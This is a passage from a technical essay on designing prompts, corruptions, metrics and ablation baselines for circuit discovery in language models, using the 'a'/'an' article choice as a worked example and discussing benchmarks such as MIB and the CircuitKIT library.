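The certified circuits were also smaller. With EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, they matched the ordinary circuits' perfect accuracy with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on greater-than. The certified IOI circuit still contained 12.9% of the model's edges, or about 4,200. Anani and colleagues also tested the circuits on prompts from a shifted distribution. On a harder version of IOI, the certified circuits reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for ordinary circuits. This experimental result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover new distributions. The theorem also doesn't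 establish that a certified edge is part of the model's real mechanism, since a discovery method with a consistent bias would select the same wrong edges from every thinned set.

Another method, CIRCUS, finds a consensus circuit across a chosen family of settings. This addresses the sensitivity to settings that Méloux and colleagues found, but only within that family. An edge can survive every setting because all the prompts come from one template, and still disappear when the template changes.

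## How to choose prompts and corruptions that do not presuppose the answer

Resampling a prompt set can't add contrasts that the set lacks, so researchers have to include them before searching for a circuit. The choice between "a" and "an" is a good example because the rule is simple, several algorithms could implement it, and studies from 2026 have tested some of those algorithms.

### Describe the behaviour, not the algorithm

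Saying that a model chooses between "a" and "an" by detecting a vowel at the start of the noun presupposes an algorithm. It is also wrong, because the article depends on the next word, which may be an adjective, as in "a young accountant". A neutral description is that the model's article fits the word it writes next. Anyone can check this from the output, and it leaves open whether the model relies on letters, sounds or memory.

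In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) wrote prompts that describe a noun without naming it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". Before each prompt they put a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", because the models otherwise often continued with something other than an article.

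The next step is to check that the model shows the behaviour. Of Hanna and Ameisen's 458 items, 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would get 77% right. The smallest Qwen-3 models they tested, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got over 80% of the "an" items right. A circuit search on the small models would find whatever makes them prefer "a", and the average score would not reveal this.

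Even in the larger models, disabling the internal features representing the upcoming noun lowered performance only on "an" items. Averaging over all 458 items would shrink such an effect to less than a quarter of its size. A prompt set for this task therefore needs equal numbers of "a" and "an" items, with results reported separately for each.

Some descriptions also fit more than one noun, so a model that calls someone who handles financial records "a bookkeeper" has not made a mistake. Hanna and Ameisen rewrote vague descriptions by hand. They also supplied the right article and checked which noun followed. Models with more than 4 billion parameters wrote the intended noun over 80% of the time.

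### List the variables and change them one at a time

The choice between "a" and "an" could depend on the noun, its first sound or letter, the word directly after the article, the article in the preceding example, or a general preference for "a". Whether the sentence needs an article at all can also vary. A narrow corruption changes one of these and holds as many of the others fixed as possible.

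| What changes | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Right article |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noun and its first sound | Someone who handles financial records is (accountant) | Someone who heals sick pets is (vet) | an / a |
| The noun, but not its first sound | The same | Someone who designs new buildings is (architect) | an / an |
| The word after the article, but not the noun | Translate the Chinese for "I saw an old accountant" | Translate the Chinese for "I saw a young accountant" | an / a |
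| The article in the example | … is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is | … is an engineer. Someone who handles financial records is | an / an |
| Whether an article is needed | Someone who handles financial records is | People who handle financial records are (accountants) | an / none |

The translation pair borrows an idea from *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Allomorphs are alternative forms of one word or ending, like "a" and "an". A Chinese sentence specifies what the model should write without showing which article English requires. Token positions must also match within each pair.

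With only the accountant–vet pair, patching would find components that distinguish finance from animals along with any that respond to sound. The accountant–architect pair helps separate them because both nouns take "an". If patching a component turns "an accountant" into "an architect", the component carries information about the noun. Patching a component that carries only the first sound would change the article in the vet pair but have no effect in the architect pair. The researcher also has to look at the noun that follows the article, because the logit difference between "an" and "a" can't show a change from "an accountant" to "an architect".

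The pair without an article can reveal components that raise "a" and "an" equally. A study that used only "a"/"an" pairs would miss them because their effects cancel out in the usual logit difference. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that such components account for much of the influence in their circuits, since only a small part of it passed through the features for the upcoming noun.

If changing the article in the example shifts the model's preference, part of the behaviour is copying. This would not show up in a prompt set where every example contained "a".

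Heimersheim and Nanda give another reason to explore with narrow corruptions. Denoising tends to detect too few components and noising too many, and a narrow set of prompts reduces both problems.

### Confirm with a corruption that changes everything

If the narrow pairs suggest a circuit, the confirmation test uses resample ablation with prompts that differ in every variable the circuit is supposed to handle. For the accountant prompt, a suitable partner is "Someone who designs new machines is an engineer. Someone who heals sick pets is". The example, its article, the description, the noun and its first sound are all different. If the circuit is also meant to explain why the model writes an article, the set also needs partners like "People who heal sick pets are".

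Testing with the accountant–vet pair alone would be too lenient. Its two prompts share the same example, so the ablated heads would still supply any information they normally take from the example's article, and a circuit that left those heads out could pass. If it then failed with the wide corruption, relying on the first test would have meant assuming that the example didn't matter.

As with the ABC prompts for IOI, the wide corruption is of little use for exploring, because it doesn't separate the components' roles.

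### Add pairs on which rival algorithms disagree

To avoid a circular test, as with entity binding, researchers need to know where the rival accounts disagree. Three accounts of the article choice make these predictions:

| Next word | Model uses the first letter | Model uses the first sound | Model recalls the article seen with this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | an | an | an |
| vet | a | a | a |
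| hour | a | an | an |
| university | an | a | a |
| "hulm", an invented word that the prompt says has a silent h | a | an | No record |

Words like "accountant" and "vet" can't distinguish between any of these accounts, and nearly all words are like them. Kim and Lee collected words that follow an article in Wikipedia and are tokens in the vocabulary of a small Llama model. Spelling and sound indicated the same article for 8,934 tokens, while spelling suggested the wrong article for 41. A model that used only the first letter would choose the right article for 99.5% of these tokens.

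Kim and Lee therefore trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of the ordinary words and tested it on the exceptions. It got all 41 exceptions right in Llama, 39 of 41 in a Qwen model and 49 of 50 in a Gemma model. The first-letter rule would get every one wrong, so the classifier had not learned spelling alone.

It is less clear whether the classifier had detected sound. Kim and Lee labelled words by the articles they follow in Wikipedia, not by their pronunciation, so the classifier may have detected a mark meaning "takes *an*". They also invented 500 word embeddings that varied only along the classifier's direction. The models' preference moved from "a" to "an" along this direction, which rules out the explanation that the models only store an article for each familiar word, but a general "takes *an*" mark would have the same effect. When they asked the models directly whether such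 a word began with a vowel sound, the direction had only a weak and inconsistent effect. Kim and Lee attribute this to a gap between using phonological information and reporting it, but we would also expect this result if the direction recorded the article.

The invented word "hulm" could help to show whether the model uses a word's sound to choose between "a" and "an", since the prompt gives its sound and the model has never seen it with an article. The best pairs for patching change the sound but keep the first letter. For example, "A period of sixty minutes is" calls for "an hour", and "A building for one family is" calls for "a house". Both nouns start with "h", so patching between these prompts can't pick up a component that carries only the first letter.

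Another rival explanation is that the model chooses an article first and then a noun that fits it. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested this by adding a vector to models' activations to steer them towards a particular noun. In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that begins with a consonant made "a" more common and "an" less common before the noun appeared. The coming noun can therefore affect the article, though this doesn't show that it does so in every sentence.

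Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature raises the logit of "an" directly. When they froze all the other features, changing the noun features had much weaker effects, so most of the influence must pass through later features. They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Their argument against this comes from a different task, choosing "is" or "are" before a number, so it does not rule this out for articles. The translation pair with "old" and "young" would be a better test.

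### Fix the metric and the ablation baseline first

The main metric could be the logit of the correct article minus the logit of the other one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several metrics and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. A researcher can do this and still fix the metric beforehand by naming the main one in advance and reporting the rest.

Accuracy is suitable for confirming a circuit but not for exploratory searches. If the logit for "an" is three lower than the logit for "a", a component that raises it by one closes a third of the gap but leaves accuracy unchanged.

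The baseline can also contain the answer. If it is the average activation over Hanna and Ameisen's items, it would come mostly from prompts that call for "a". An empty circuit might then output "a" and be right on 77% of items. Running the empty circuit before any search would reveal this, and averaging over equal numbers of "a" and "an" prompts would reduce it.

In some models, a researcher who chose the baseline after seeing the results could make the same circuit look good or bad. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues scored IOI circuits in six models in two ways (*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026). The Gemma-2-2B circuit scored 1.00 when they replaced the rest of the model's activations with corrupted ones, and 0.24 when they used zeros. For Phi-2, the two scores were 0.98 and 1.00. Each circuit kept about 70% of its model's components,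 so even the score of 0.24 came from a circuit that included most of the model.

### Hold out whole templates, then try ordinary text

New nouns in the same sentence frame are an easy test because a circuit could depend on regularities in the frame. In "Someone who … is", the noun nearly always directly follows the article, and an example with an article comes before it. A transfer test, which measures a circuit on prompts unlike those used to find it, should therefore use frames that played no part in the search, such as the translation prompts or questions like those in *What's the plan?*. The drop in score has to be compared with the variation between samples from a single frame.

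Kim and Lee also tested ordinary text, using Wikipedia sentences that contain "a" or "an". They trained a linear map to predict the word after the article from the activation where the model chooses the article. In late layers, the map's top five guesses included the correct word up to about 90% of the time. They then used the map to find the part of that activation that represents the sound of the word after the article, and changed only that part. At the best layers, this flipped 84% to 90% of the models' article choices.

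However, Kim and Lee kept only sentences where the model's top predictions matched both the actual article and the next word. This excludes contexts where several nouns are possible and a model might well choose the article first. They also say that their experiment does not identify the exact computations and that a circuit-level account is still needed.

### What MIB supplies

The MIB benchmark provides counterfactuals for four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from an existing test. Each original prompt has fixed counterfactuals, so every method is tested on the same contrasts. In the two multiple-choice tasks, some counterfactuals change the answer labels or the order of the options, which changes the correct answer. Others change the meaning of the question, which may or may not change the answer.

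Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing a name in an IOI sentence with a random one changes the task from producing the indirect object to choosing it over a random name. Similarly, if a prompt calls for "an", a counterfactual that calls for "a" tests the choice between the two forms, while one that calls for no article tests whether the model writes an article.

Mueller and colleagues score circuits using the difference between the logits of the original answer and the counterfactual's answer. This difference is always zero when the two answers are the same, so the scores need counterfactuals that change the answer. The scores combine faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They show which search method works best for a given contrast, but not whether any one circuit is right or would survive a different contrast. Mueller and colleagues also trained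 a model with a known IOI circuit, which lets them check whether a method finds the correct edges.

The benchmark also keeps a private test set, which for IOI contains new names and objects. This is a weaker test than new sentence frames. The arithmetic task uses six wordings for each pair of numbers. Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally do well on both the original prompts and the counterfactuals before anyone analyses it. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the IOI prompts right but 6% of the colour questions, so a circuit for the colour questions in that model would explain very little.

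### CircuitKIT's corruptions and checks

CircuitKIT, a software library by Seth and colleagues, is for researchers with their own data. The user writes templates for the clean and corrupted prompts, and the library fills them from a table. If the user has no corrupted prompts, the library can make them with standard language-processing tools such as grammar parsers.

Three of its main corruptions are meant to change the answer by swapping a named person or place for another, swapping a content word for another of the same part of speech, or reversing who does what to whom. Two others, which are for robustness tests and not circuit searches, are meant to preserve the answer by rewording the prompt or adding an irrelevant sentence.

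None of the answer-changing corruptions fits the article task well. "Someone who handles financial records is" contains no named person or place to swap. Replacing "financial" with another adjective may not lead to a noun that takes the other article, and the tool has no rule based on sound. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that their corruptions may have nothing to change in some prompts, and recommend that users supply their own in those cases.

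Before a search, the library grades the dataset green, yellow or red. Among other things, it checks that:

- the two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens;
- the answer is a single token;
- the model is right often enough;
- the logit difference is large enough to trace;
- the classes are balanced.

These checks could expose the shortage of "an" items and the small models' failure on them. But a balanced set of words like "accountant" and "vet" could pass every check, because none of them tests for rival explanations.

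In one test on refusing harmful requests, the library dropped 69 of 334 pairs because their tokens did not line up. The resulting circuit recovered 85% of the model's behaviour when the rest of the model received corrupted activations. When the rest was set to zero instead, the circuit's score fell below the score for harmless requests, and its output leaned towards complying. The circuit scored the same on reworded prompts, but the library rejected rewordings that changed the length, so the test covered only the mildest rewordings.

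### Prompts written by language models

Hanna and Ameisen had Claude 4 Sonnet write all their descriptions, then filtered them by hand. Wu and Barez had GPT-4o paraphrase exam questions. Both used a language model to write or reword clean inputs. This is easier than generating matched corruptions, which must also change the intended variable, leave the others alone and keep the same number of tokens.

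CircuitKIT includes checks that would also be useful for generated pairs. They check token counts and whether the answer changes as intended, and use embeddings to measure how far the meaning shifts. CircuitKIT also reports how much the corruptions change the model's behaviour on average. Seth and colleagues have not yet confirmed that automatically generated pairs carry a useful signal on three existing test sets, which cover harmful requests, truthfulness and stereotypes.

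None of these checks would reveal that a kind of example is missing. A language model asked for nouns that take "an" would probably list few like "hour", because such words are rare, so the researcher has to ask for them specifically.

### Limits

No prompt set is neutral, because the list of variables depends on what the researcher thinks of. Kim and Lee carefully separated spelling from sound but still left a third possibility open. Natural text doesn't solve this, since sentences with "an hour" are rare there too.

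Changing one variable at a time also misses interactions. The example's article might matter only when the model's prediction of the noun is uncertain. Testing every combination of five variables with two values each would take 32 kinds of prompt.

Each contrast also takes time. On GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, Seth and colleagues needed 87 seconds to find and score one IOI circuit with EAP-IG and 3,322 seconds with ACDC. Five narrow corruptions and a wide one, in three sentence frames, would require 18 searches, or about 26 minutes with EAP-IG and nearly 17 hours with ACDC. Writing and checking the pairs by hand probably takes longer than the searches.

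### What a paper should report

A reader needs enough detail to tell which parts of a circuit come from the model and which from the prompts. A paper should give:

- the behaviour in terms of inputs and outputs, with the hypothesis stated separately;
- every template and pair, or the code that makes them, and how many pairs the researchers dropped and why;
- what each corruption changes and what it holds constant, including anything present in every prompt;
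- the model's performance on clean and corrupted prompts, separately for each answer;
- the main metric, the ablation baseline and the prompts behind any averages, and which of these the researchers fixed before the search;
- the rival explanations they considered, and the results on pairs where these disagree;
- scores for each template, including the held-out ones, with the spread across individual prompts;
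- the overlap between circuits found on fresh samples of the same prompts, and the score of a random circuit of the same size;
- the range of sentences the claim covers, such as "indefinite articles directly before a noun, when the context determines the noun".
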